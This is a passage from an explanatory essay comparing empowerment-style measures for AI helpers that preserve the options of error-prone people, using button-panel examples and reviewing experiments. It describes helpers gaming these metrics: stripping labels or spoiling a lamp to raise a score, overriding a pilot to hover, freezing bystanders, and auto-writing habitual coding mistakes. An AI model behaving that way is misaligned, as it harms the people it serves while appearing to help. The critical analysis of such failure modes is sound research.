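# Preserving other people's future options when those people are boundedly rational

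## What it means to preserve another person's options

Preserving another person's options means acting so that they can still bring about many different outcomes, whatever they turn out to want. Philosophers have defended such a duty on several grounds, and in the past decade or so researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have tried to state it precisely enough for a machine to follow. Most of their formulas assume that the other person always chooses the best way to get what they want. Because people don't always do this, it is much less clear what a helper should protect.

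Suppose a helper, human or machine, is building a control panel for someone whose wishes it does not know. It can choose any number of buttons, k, each bringing about a different outcome, and the person will press once. Heitzig and Potham (2026) pose nearly this problem in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, in which a robot picks k and a person then picks one of k actions with k different outcomes. If the person never errs, the helper should fit as many buttons as it can, since each adds an outcome the person might want and removes none. If the person sometimes presses the wrong button, each added button is also another one they could press by mistake.

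A state is how things stand at some moment, such as when the panel is lit and nobody has pressed a button yet. An action is something a person can do in that state, such as pressing the third button. A goal is a condition the person would like to hold, such as a warm room. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the same person follows different policies for different goals, such as warmth and quiet. An option is an outcome that some course of action open to the person would bring about, and their menu is the set of options they face at one moment.

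A person's options are the outcomes they can reach, so counting their available actions can mislead. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), a paper on robots that assist people without knowing their goals, gives the example of a person facing four doors that a robot controls. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so opening all four gives the person no more options than opening only B and C.

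### Why protect options instead of guessing goals

A helper that tries to infer a person's goal from their behaviour, instead of preserving their options, can infer the wrong one. Du and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where a robot could move four heavy blocks that hemmed in a simulated person. One version of the robot kept a list of candidate goals and updated its guess as the person moved. With two candidates on the list, one of them correct, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials, in 2.57 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from the list, success fell to 55%. The robot would put a block on the square the person wanted, and the person would wait beside it, which gave the robot no further evidence, so both stayed stuck. A second version of the robot ignored goals and moved blocks to widen the range of positions the person could reach. The person then reached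 the goal every time, but took 4.8 steps on average.

Guessing the person's goal therefore works better than the alternative when the list of candidate goals is short and correct, and much worse when it isn't. However, the simulated person always headed greedily for the goal, so the experiment shows how much a bad list of goals hurts performance but very little about people who make mistakes.

Goals also change, sometimes because of the choice itself. Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making, remarked that people do not know how well they like cheese until they have eaten some. And a person's goals may be inconsistent with one another. Heitzig and Potham point out that assistance games, a standard framework in which a machine learns a person's preferences by interacting with them, require the person to have a true, discoverable set of preferences. Their own robot forms no beliefs about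 what anyone wants.

The helper must still make some guesses. It needs a list of goals a person might have and a human model, which describes how the person would act in pursuit of each goal. The list itself can bias the result. If it includes forty room temperatures but only two states of the lamp, a helper that counts attainable goals will put most of its effort into the heating. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion and suggest that treating every possible state of the world as a possible goal would avoid the need for a separate list.

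When there are more goals than buttons, the helper must also decide what each button does. Heitzig and Potham describe a variant in which each button commits the robot to one policy. The robot picks k goals at random and finds the best policy for each. It then assigns every other goal to the policy that serves it best, finds the best policy for each resulting group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The procedure assumes that the person always presses the button that suits them best, which a boundedly rational person may not do.

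### How people fall short of perfect choice

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon described the "economic man" on whom economists had built their theories. He has ample knowledge of his circumstances, a stable ordering of preferences, and enough computational skill to find the action that best satisfies them. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in any choice of real complexity. He proposed replacing this "global" rationality with a "limited" kind, now usually called bounded rationality, that fits the information and computing power people actually have. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists the limits as information, computation and time, and describes the typical response to them as satisficing, or looking for something good enough instead of the best.

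Simon's model separates the alternatives objectively open to someone from the smaller set they consider and choose from. He located some of the limits on what a person can do inside the person. Someone selling a house, for example, sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer above it, without working out what later buyers might bid. Chess players also limit their search. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he could examine fewer than 100 lines by looking only for clearly won positions. This search leaves out the many won positions that the player cannot clearly recognize as won.

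Satisficing need not be a mistake, since further search takes time and effort. Departures from rationality are a problem for a helper when people fail by the standard of their own goals, and it helps to distinguish noise, bias and inconsistency. Noise is random error, as when someone who wants the lamp presses the fan button today and the blind button tomorrow. Bias is error in a constant direction, as when a person reaches for the top-left button whatever they want. Noise averages out over many presses, so the wanted button comes up most often, but bias can hide which button the person wants however many presses we observe. Inconsistency is a conflict between choices made at different times or under different descriptions. A person may set the alarm at night and cancel it in the morning, or press a button marked "keep warm" but avoid the same button when it is marked "burn gas". We can measure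 a noisy or biased person's errors against their settled goal, but when choices conflict, it is not obvious which of them was the error.

The standard model of noise in a person's choices is the Boltzmann rule. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action.

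If the button a person wants has value 1 and every other button has value 0, the chance that they press the right one is e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where k is the number of buttons. Heitzig and Potham use this formula for their menu problem. If β = 2, the person succeeds 88% of the time with two buttons, 45% with ten, and 13% with fifty. The wanted button is always about 7.39 (e^2) times as likely to be pressed as any particular wrong one, but the chance of a mistake grows because there are more wrong buttons. A steadier person, with β = 5, still succeeds 75% of the time with fifty buttons.

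The rule has two weaknesses that bear on the panel. The first is that it ignores layout, although fifty buttons in labelled groups are surely easier to use than fifty blank ones. A modeller can repair this by letting β vary with the situation, as Heitzig and Potham allow, and the helper then has a reason to put people in situations where they choose well. The second, more serious weakness is that the Boltzmann rule always makes the best action the most likely one, so it cannot describe someone who reliably presses the wrong button. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) partly addresses this by mixing two kinds of behaviour. With some probability the person follows a habit, and otherwise they choose by the Boltzmann rule. A strong enough habit of pressing the top-left button makes that button easy to get and all the others hard. Modelling inconsistency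 requires a further change, since both parts of the mixture take the person's goal as given.

### Options a person could take and options they would manage to take

In *Ability and possibility*, Schwarz (2020) describes Maisy, who wants to open a safe but does not know its ten-digit combination. In one sense she can open it, because she can dial the right digits and dialling them opens the door. In the more natural sense she cannot, because she has the skill and the opportunity but lacks the information. On his first analysis, the natural sense requires that some decision within her power would lead her to open the safe, and that she knows which decision it is.

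Suppose Maisy owns the safe and has lost the paper with the combination on it. The contents are still an available option, because some course of action open to her would get them. They are not a usable option, meaning one she would fairly reliably attain if she wanted it. She could try every combination in turn, but at ten seconds a try, finding the right one would take her about 1,600 years on average. Which options are usable therefore also depends on how much time a person has.

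The difference determines what counts as harm. Suppose a helper burns the paper with the combination on it. Maisy is still physically able to turn the dial and open the safe, so a helper that tracks only available options would register no loss. By the same measure, a helper that copies the combination onto a card and gives it to her has done nothing for her. Is an option preserved as long as the person could take it, or only if they would manage to take it when they wanted to?

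An argument from Schwarz favours the stricter reading, at least for duties. If opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, we would not say that Maisy is obliged to open it, or blame her for leaving it shut, even though some string of digits would open it. If an option she cannot find is no basis for holding her responsible, it is hard to see why a helper should get credit for preserving it for her. Usability requires more than knowledge, though, since someone who knows the combination but whose hands shake too badly to dial it is no more able to open the safe than Maisy is.

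Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, reached a similar position in a June 2020 talk, *Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities*. Turner had defined power as how well one could achieve a goal by acting optimally, averaged over many different goals. By that definition, a person facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot is probably still powerful, because human brains are not secure systems and some bizarre series of twitches might incapacitate everyone watching and leave the person free to go. But no one in that position could find the twitches. Turner therefore proposed measuring people's power by the policies their minds can actually find. To do this, one would give a learning algorithm of about human ability the person's history and a goal, evaluate how well the policy it comes up with would do, and average the results over many goals.

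The example is far-fetched, but the mistake it exposes is common. A helper that assumes people act optimally will count options they have no hope of using, and so underestimate how much help they need. The weakness in Turner's proposal is that "find" is hard to define. When Ben Pace asked in the discussion how to tell findable policies from unfindable ones, Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's data or stopping its search after a set time, but admitted to having no clean answer.

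In the panel example, the number of usable options depends heavily on the cut-off for "fair reliability". If it means at least an even chance, and β stays at 2, the person gets the button they want 51% of the time with eight buttons and 48% with nine. Adding the ninth button therefore gives the person one more available option but reduces the number of usable ones from eight to zero. This sudden drop is caused by the cut-off, and a measure that counts reliability by degrees would avoid it. But under the Boltzmann rule, each added button makes all the existing ones slightly less reliable, whatever the cut-off.

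### Preserving, increasing and satisfying

A helper can do three things for the person at the panel. It can keep the present buttons working, which preserves the person's options. It can wire up a new button, which increases them. Or it can press a button on the person's behalf, which may satisfy a preference but leaves their options unchanged or reduced. Du and colleagues illustrate the difference between increasing options and acting for someone with a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path, or it could pick the person up and carry them through. Either way the person reaches the far end, but only the cleared path lets them go back, stop halfway, or make the trip tomorrow without the robot.

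Preserving people's options and increasing them require different instructions. Heitzig and Potham note that a machine could pursue some other aim while never letting people's power fall below its starting level, or it could aim to increase that power. They develop the second approach and warn that the constraint in the first may be impossible to satisfy. For example, if damp will ruin one of the buttons whatever the helper does, and the helper cannot fit a replacement, the person will lose an option. A helper that only preserves options also won't improve the position of someone who has two poor ones, but it has less reason to rearrange their life.

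When a person makes mistakes, it becomes hard to tell whether a change adds options or takes them away. Removing forty of the fifty buttons eliminates forty options. At β = 2, it also raises the chance of a correct press from 13% to 45% for anyone whose goal is among the remaining ten, and lowers it to zero for everyone else.

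## Measures that ignore mistakes or count them as freedom

A helper deciding whether to remove forty of the fifty buttons needs a way to score the fifty-button panel and the ten-button panel. The best-known measure, channel-capacity empowerment, gives the larger panel the higher score no matter how often the person presses the wrong button. Several newer measures account for how the person behaves, but they can give a higher score to someone who presses at random than to someone who always gets what they want.

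### What a person could reach

Channel-capacity empowerment comes from *Empowerment* (2005) by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who wanted a general measure of how well placed an animal or robot is. They noticed that more sugar around a bacterium, higher social status for a chimpanzee and more money in a person's bank account all open up more courses of action. They couldn't just count actions, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. Instead, they treated the agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and its later sensor readings as the output. Later authors usually replace the sensor readings with the state of the world.

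The mutual information between an action A and a later state S is the number of bits that the state carries, on average, about which action the agent took. It can be written as

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is our uncertainty about the outcome before we learn the action, and the second is what remains afterwards. The result depends on how often the agent takes each action. Someone who always presses the same button transmits nothing, since we already knew what they would do. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest value that any pattern of actions could produce:

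C = max over all p(a) of I(A; S).

If k reliable buttons each produce a different outcome, pressing them equally often gives the maximum, C = log₂ k. Two buttons give 1 bit, eight give 3 bits and fifty give 5.6 bits.

Empowerment doesn't require anyone to press the buttons in that pattern. Klyubin and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe the maximizing pattern as a device for scoring a state, not a model of what the human will do. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, likewise treats empowerment as a property of the state, the available actions and their effects, not of anyone's policy. Fifty buttons therefore score 5.6 bits whether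 they are labelled well, labelled wrongly or left blank.

Capacity falls when the equipment malfunctions, but not when the person makes a mistake. Suppose there are two buttons and the person gets the wrong outcome 12% of the time. If the wiring is faulty, so that each button produces the other's outcome 12% of the time, the capacity is 0.47 bits. If the wiring is sound and the person presses the wrong button 12% of the time, as they would at β = 2, the capacity is 1 bit. A helper that maximizes capacity will therefore repair the wiring but has no reason to label the buttons, even though the person is equally likely to be disappointed in both cases.

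Two methods for limiting a machine's side effects have the same gap. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a penalty for making states of the world harder to reach. It defines a state's reachability as the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps needed to reach the state and γ is a number slightly below 1. If the quickest route takes five steps and γ is 0.9, the reachability is about 0.59. This measure counts only the best route, even if the person affected would never find it.

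Attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner and two co-authors introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), leaves the person out. It gives the machine a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes the machine's own ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this avoids giving the machine a reason to protect particular abilities. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method produces cautious behaviour even when the auxiliary goals are random. But a robot that shuffled the labels on somebody's panel would receive little or no penalty, so long as it could still work the panel itself. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, by Yang, Cakmak and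 colleagues (2025), makes the general point that both methods abstract away from agents' policies.

### A test with fallible pilots

A measure that ignores people's mistakes might still help people who make them. The main early evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who tested an empowerment-based assistant with real users in 2020. In their grid experiment, the robot estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves, counting the distinct resulting arrangements of person and blocks, and taking the logarithm of that count. The estimate assumed only that the person could step into any free neighbouring square.

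How much a bad list of possible goals reduces success depends heavily on the layout. When four blocks hemmed the person in, guessing from a list of every square succeeded only 50% of the time, no better than guessing from a short list that left out the true goal, even though the full list always includes it. The results were much closer when two blocks trapped the person in a corner. Goal inference then succeeded in 100% of trials with a short, correct list, 90% with a list of every square, and 92% with a short list that left out the true goal. The empowerment method succeeded every time, taking 5.24 steps on average against 4.35 for goal inference with the short, correct list.

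For the tests with people, Du and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A software copilot could override the player's controls, but it couldn't observe where the flags were, and its only evidence of their position was the player's last 20 inputs. The copilot earned a reward for successful landings, and one version also earned a small bonus for being in states from which ten random sequences of actions would end in widely scattered positions. This bonus was a stand-in for empowerment that took little compute.

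Before recruiting anyone, they tested both copilots with simulated pilots, each with a particular flaw. One pilot chose a wrong action 30% of the time. It landed 8.5% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the bonus. Another pilot repeated its previous action 85% of the time. It landed only 11.9% of the time alone, and both copilots helped it considerably, but the bonus added nothing (37.3% with it, 38.4% without). This suggests that the bonus helps most against random errors, but the evidence is weak because they tested only one pilot of each kind.

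Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that had the bonus. They also agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control higher with it too, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Several said the copilot made the craft steadier but took away some of their control over the side thrusters.

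People who made many mistakes still benefited from a measure that ignores mistakes. One reason may be that a slow, stable lander leaves more time to recover from a bad input. The copilot could also adapt to each user, because it trained on that person's play and earned a reward for landing. The experiment therefore supports adding some empowerment to an assistant that already has a task, but does not show that empowerment alone would be enough.

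Du and colleagues found that giving the bonus too much weight made the copilot override the pilot and hover. A landed craft stays in one place, so landing scores badly on any measure of future positions. The same problem arises whenever reaching a goal reduces someone's options, as when someone wants to sit at the far end of a narrow tunnel. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that obstructs their decision for that reason. This objection would apply even to people who never made mistakes.

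### What a person actually does

Channel capacity is also hard to compute, since it requires a search over every possible pattern of actions and a simulator to try them in. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, avoid both by observing the agent that needs help, which they call the leader, as it follows its actual policy. They define three measures:

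- Discrete choice is the number of states that the leader has any chance of occupying after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

In a typical test, the leader has to get through a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. A helper that maximizes the leader's choice has a reason to stand there, although it knows nothing about the reward on the other side.

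Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader is Boltzmann-rational, so it takes every action with some probability, however small. Discrete choice therefore goes back to measuring what the leader could reach. Entropic choice weights each state by its probability, so the leader's errors affect it, but so does randomness that has nothing to do with the leader. Suppose four buttons each produce one of four outcomes at random. Entropic choice is 2 bits, the same as for a working panel, even though the choice of button makes no difference.

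Myers and colleagues introduced effective empowerment, which removes this second kind of randomness. It is the mutual information between the person's current action and the state at a randomly chosen later time, under the policies that the person and the helper actually follow. A helper looking ahead adds up these amounts over time, giving less weight to later ones. For the panel with random outcomes, effective empowerment is zero. Myers and colleagues used actual policies partly because a helper can sample how the person behaves now but not how they would behave under a better policy.

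If each action has a certain outcome, H(S | A) is zero, and entropic choice and the information under the actual policy are equal, as Franzmeyer and colleagues point out. On a reliable panel with a different outcome for each button, both are simply the entropy of the person's presses. The consequences are easy to check by hand. Suppose there are four such buttons and the person wants the first one, which has value 1, while the others have value 0. At β = 2 they press the right button with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 3) = 0.711 and each wrong one with probability 0.096. The entropy is

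−0.711 log₂ 0.711 − 3 × 0.096 log₂ 0.096 ≈ 1.32 bits.

The table gives the same calculation for other people who want the first button.

| How the person presses | Gets what they want | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first button | 100% | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 5 | 98% | 2 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 2 | 71% | 2 bits | 1.32 bits |
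| At random | 25% | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Always the second button | 0% | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Effective empowerment is highest for the person who presses at random. It is zero for the person who always succeeds and for the person who never succeeds because of a fixed habit. Among the Boltzmann-rational people, those who choose worse score higher. Mistakes raise the score because they make a person's choices less predictable, and the calculation counts unpredictability as influence.

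A defender of the measure can reply that a helper doesn't need to compare different people. It compares its own possible actions for the same person, who is about equally noisy whichever action it takes, so the noise should cancel out. This is a good reply when the helper changes only the effects of the person's actions. For example, if blocks hem someone in so that their movements make no difference, their effective empowerment is zero, and clearing a path raises it.

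However, people choose more randomly in some situations than in others. Suppose the person in our example chooses with β = 5 when the four buttons have clear labels and β = 1 when they are blank. Removing the labels lowers the person's chance of success from 98% to 48% but raises their effective empowerment from 0.17 to 1.83 bits, so a helper that maximized effective empowerment would do this.

The same thing can happen when β stays fixed. At β = 2, the person scores 1.32 bits because they want the first button more than the others. If the first button turns on a lamp, the helper could dim the bulb until the person no longer cares about it. The person would then have no reason to prefer any button, so they would press at random and score 2 bits. The helper would have raised the score by spoiling the one thing the person wanted, without making the four outcomes any harder to tell apart.

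Testing the measure with a single fixed goal may be unfair, since the person might want any of several things. Varying the goal stops the measure from penalizing competence, but only because the measure then equals channel capacity, which ignores mistakes. If the person wants each of the four outcomes equally often, and the helper sees their presses without knowing the goal, someone who always chooses correctly presses each button a quarter of the time and scores 2 bits. The person with β = 2 and the person who presses at random also press each button a quarter of the time overall, so they score 2 bits too.

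An alternative measure is how much the outcome reveals about the person's goal, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation. In the example with four equally likely goals, it is 2 bits for the perfect chooser, 0.68 bits at β = 2 and zero for someone who presses at random, so it ranks them correctly. They prove that goal revelation never exceeds the information carried by the person's actual actions, and that this information never exceeds channel capacity.

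But goal revelation can stay the same even when people stop getting what they want. Suppose someone rewires the panel so that the lamp button starts the fan, the fan button moves the blind, and so on, while the person using it still trusts the labels. That person never gets what they want, but an observer who knows the wiring can still work out their goal from the outcome every time, so goal revelation stays at 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that relabelling the outcomes in this way never changes the information, even when it reduces every chance of success to zero. A measure can detect this fault only if it depends on whether people get what they were trying to get, as goal-attainment power does.

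### When more influence means more reward

Myers and colleagues offer a theorem in defence of effective empowerment. Let E be the person's effective empowerment over a long horizon, and let J be the reward they achieve, averaged over the rewards they might care about, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem is that

√E ≤ (β/e) × J,

where e is about 2.718. Equivalently, J is at least (e/β)√E. A helper that raises effective empowerment therefore raises a floor under the person's average reward, without ever finding out what they want.

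The result assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and that the possible rewards are spread evenly over the states, so that the person is no more likely to care about one state than another. It also assumes that the person can reach every state given unlimited time and that the horizon is long enough.

A random presser can get the top score without contradicting the theorem because the panel does not meet the assumption about reaching every state. The proof uses that assumption to argue that the person's starting point and first actions no longer matter in the distant future. We can then learn about the distant future from an early action only by learning which reward the person is pursuing, so the effect of a random press fades. But on this panel, one press permanently settles the outcome. At β = 0.1, a person's presses are almost random, so √E is greater than 1, but the right-hand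 side of the inequality cannot exceed 0.037, and the inequality fails. The theorem therefore does not cover irreversible choices, where people most need someone to protect their options.

One step of the proof also looks unsound. A lemma implies that a Boltzmann-rational person's actions carry at most (β/e)² nats of information about their reward. The next step tightens this limit by multiplying it by the square of the person's expected reward, which is at most 1, but the lemma does not justify this. With four buttons, four equally likely goals and β = 2, the actions carry 0.47 nats (0.68 bits), which is within the original limit of 0.54 but above the tighter one of 0.27.

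Even if the proof can be repaired, the guarantee is limited. It concerns an average over all possible rewards, so a person with one particular goal can lose while the average rises. It is also only a lower bound, so a helper can raise effective empowerment while leaving the actual reward unchanged, or even lowering it, as long as the reward stays above the bound. The bound falls as people become more reliable. At β = 50 it is only 0.054√E, so it guarantees very little to someone who almost never errs. The guarantee does not cover people with a fixed habit of choosing wrongly, because the Boltzmann rule does not describe them.

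### Kitchens and bystanders

Myers and colleagues trained helpers to maximize effective empowerment. A learning system predicted later states with and without the human's action as an input, and the helper's reward was larger the more the action improved the prediction. On the grid with two movable blocks, this method ended up doing about as well as Du and colleagues' method. With five or more blocks, it did much better, and Du and colleagues' method did worse than a helper that moved at random.

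They then tried it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The helper moved ingredients and dishes while a simulated human prepared the meals. The table gives average scores in three kitchens for this helper and three others: one that inferred the human's reward, one that used the older method, and one that acted at random.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random |
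|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new helper did best in all three kitchens, though in one of them a helper acting at random came fairly close. The simulated human was a program trained to imitate recorded play, so it presumably reproduced some human mistakes. But its policy was fixed, so it could not get flustered or start to rely on the helper as a person might. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently. The kitchens also suit the measure, because a helper that passes the onions makes the cook's actions more effective, and comparing the helper's actions for the same person works well in such cases.

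Yang and colleagues use effective empowerment differently, to detect harm to people the assistant isn't trying to help. They generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant, and compared the bystander's score under a trained assistant with the score under one that acted at random. Assistants trained to empower the user lowered the bystander's score in 27% to 56% of grids, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal lowered it in 49% to 96%, with the highest rate among those that could freeze the bystander in place.

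Freezing a bystander lowers their effective empowerment by taking away their influence. Putting up a signpost for a bystander who is wandering around lost could lower it too. The two cases can be distinguished by writing mutual information as H(A) − H(A | S) and looking at each term separately. The signpost lowers H(A) by making the person's actions more predictable. Freezing raises H(A | S) because later events no longer show what the person tried to do. A helper that looks only at the difference between the terms cannot tell whether someone has lost control or stopped hesitating. The problem didn't arise in Yang and colleagues' grids, where the bystander followed a path-planning algorithm and was never lost.

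### Finishing what is predictable

If unpredictable actions carry the most information, a helper can save people effort by taking over the predictable ones. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often get the first few words right, then write a function the programmer didn't ask for. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would finish the obvious part and stop where the programmer had a decision to make.

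To train it, they took finished programs and cut each one at a random point. A language model then estimated the probability of the text after the cut, without access to the problem the program was meant to solve. They kept the longest stretch of that text whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to produce that stretch and then stop. This relates to effective empowerment because the information a person's next word carries about the future cannot exceed the entropy of that word. If the word is easy to predict, it carries little information, so the assistant may as well write it.

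Entropy sets only an upper limit on influence, so stopping where entropy is high doesn't guarantee that the person has reached a decision that matters. A word can be hard to predict and still make no difference, as when a programmer could give a variable any of twenty names. It can also be hard to predict because the programmer is confused.

Eighteen people tried the assistant on programming problems. Each spent 25 minutes on a problem without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the new assistant, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to short suggestions. Fourteen people (78%) said they would enjoy using the new one more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and it interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. They deleted fewer characters per accepted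 suggestion (9.6 compared with 12.9), but the new assistant's suggestions were about half as long, so there was less to delete. 61% found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance in so small a group.

These results cover what people liked and what they did with the suggestions, but not whether they solved more problems. Ellis and colleagues tested that with simulated programmers on 554 problems. When the language model Gemma-3-27B-it simulated the programmer, the success rate was 17.6% with the new assistant, built on a small Llama model, and 7.0% with the best alternative. When a larger Llama model simulated the programmer, the rates were 28.2% and 17.0%. The simulated programmers could reject suggestions, so these gains suggest that the method does more than produce text that people find agreeable.

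The threshold for "predictable" was about 80% in the simulations, so the assistant learned to write only what was nearly certain. In the study with people it was about 6%, which lets the assistant continue well past the point where the text is obvious. Ellis and colleagues chose that setting after a pilot study in which participants tended to prefer it. The preference for the new assistant is therefore good evidence that people like shorter suggestions that end at sensible places, but weaker evidence for leaving every real decision to the programmer.

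A more basic difficulty is that habitual errors are predictable too. If a programmer always makes loops run one step too far, a model that has learned from such code will assign the mistake a high probability. This method counts the faulty line as carrying little information, so it would have the assistant write it. Similarly, if the person at the panel always reaches for the top-left button, a helper built this way would press it for them.

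The training data did nothing to prevent this. Language models wrote the example programs, and Ellis and colleagues did not remove programs that failed their tests. The lay summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, published with the paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes the method as training on text that the assistant is confident every human would write. This filters out individual quirks but not the mistakes that nearly everyone makes.

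For now, the programmer can still reject a bad suggestion, although people are unlikely to notice an error they would have made themselves. Ellis and colleagues also expect the method to suit assistants that identify when a person would predictably take an action and take it automatically. Such an assistant would carry out the person's habitual mistakes without giving them a chance to notice.

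## Measuring what a person can bring about on purpose

A measure that falls when people make mistakes has to depend on what they are trying to do. Goal-attainment power, which Heitzig and Potham proposed in 2025 and revised in 2026, adds up the goals a person might have, giving more weight to those the person would attain more reliably. It can therefore fall when a helper adds an option.

### From goals to a score

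The helper starts with a list of possible goals and a model of how the person acts under each one. If the person reaches for the top-left button no matter what they want, the model contains the same policy for every goal.

For each goal g, the helper then works out how attainable the goal is from the present state s. Call this C_g(s). If the goal already holds, C_g(s) = 1. Otherwise

C_g(s) = γ × E[C_g(s′)],

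where s′ is the next state, E is the average over everything that might happen next, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The average uses the policy the person would follow for g, together with the expected behaviour of the helper and everyone else. If the situation ends without the goal being met, C_g is zero. The result is the probability that the person attains the goal, marked down for delay. With γ = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps scores 0.90.

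Finally, the helper combines the goals into a single number of bits:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list and ζ, the reliability preference, is greater than 1. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain and without delay scores log₂ k, the same as their channel capacity. The table shows what happens with four buttons when the person is less than perfect, using ζ = 2 and ignoring delay.

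| How the person presses | Chance of success for each goal | Sum of squares | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the wanted button | 100% | 4 | 2 bits |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 5 | 98% | 3.84 | 1.94 bits |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 2 | 71% | 2.02 | 1.02 bits |
| Always the second button | 100% for one goal, 0% for three | 1 | 0 bits |
| At random | 25% | 0.25 | −2 bits |

The random presser scored highest on effective empowerment but scores lowest on this measure. The measure also detects the rewired panel that goal revelation missed, because every C_g falls to zero when the panel is rewired.

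The last two rows are more debatable. If all four goals are equally likely, both people get what they want a quarter of the time. The person stuck in a habit still scores two bits more, because they are certain to achieve one of their goals and the exponent ζ gives extra weight to certainty.

### What follows from the axioms

Heitzig and Potham derive part of this formula from axioms, which are conditions they think any such measure should meet. For the attainability of a single goal, they require C to depend only on the probabilities of what will happen. C must be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, 1 when the goal already holds, and less than 1 otherwise. C must also be calculable from its values one step later, using a rule that is continuous, increasing, and unaffected by outcomes that two situations share.

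These conditions imply only that C is some increasing function F of the average of another increasing function f of the later values. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest version, in which f changes nothing and F multiplies by γ. They considered stricter axioms that would have forced a particular form, but thought these hard to defend without assuming rational choice. A 50% chance therefore counts for half as much as a certainty because they chose the simplest formula. The original conditions also allow C = γ√p for a goal the person attains on the next step with probability p, which would make a 50% chance count for about 70% as much as a certainty.

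More of the formula for combining goals follows from axioms. All goals must count alike, a gain on any goal must raise the score, and adding an unattainable goal to the list must change nothing. Together with an independence condition, these make the score a function of a sum over goals. Delaying every goal equally must also not change which of two situations scores higher, and this condition leads to a power of C. The logarithm comes from requiring that the scores of unconnected situations add up. For example, a reliable two-button panel in the kitchen and a reliable four-button panel in the bedroom should together give 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

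The requirement that ζ exceed 1 comes from an axiom that assumes a preference for reliability. Under this axiom, moving attainability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. For example, changing someone's chances at two goals from 60% and 40% to 80% and 20% must increase their power. With ζ = 2, the sum of the squared chances rises from 0.52 to 0.68. Heitzig and Potham defend the axiom by saying that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. Suppose each toss leads to one of two outcomes, and all four outcomes are different. With ζ = 2, the certain outcomes give a sum of 2 and the coin tosses give 4 × ¼ = 1. With ζ = 1, both sums would be 2.

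The argument for setting ζ at exactly 2 is based on symmetry. A person who controls which of k outcomes happens scores log₂ k. If each outcome is equally likely and chance alone decides, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k only when ζ = 2. This symmetry makes the scale tidy, but it is not evidence of how much reliability people want.

Requiring all goals to count equally also has a drawback. If a panel has one button that calls an ambulance and another that lowers the blind, losing either reduces the score by the same amount. Heitzig and Potham note that a helper could instead weight the sum by how likely each goal is, but it would then have to form beliefs about what people want.

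### When another button stops helping

With k buttons that each bring about a different goal, a Boltzmann-rational person's chance of success is, as before,

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

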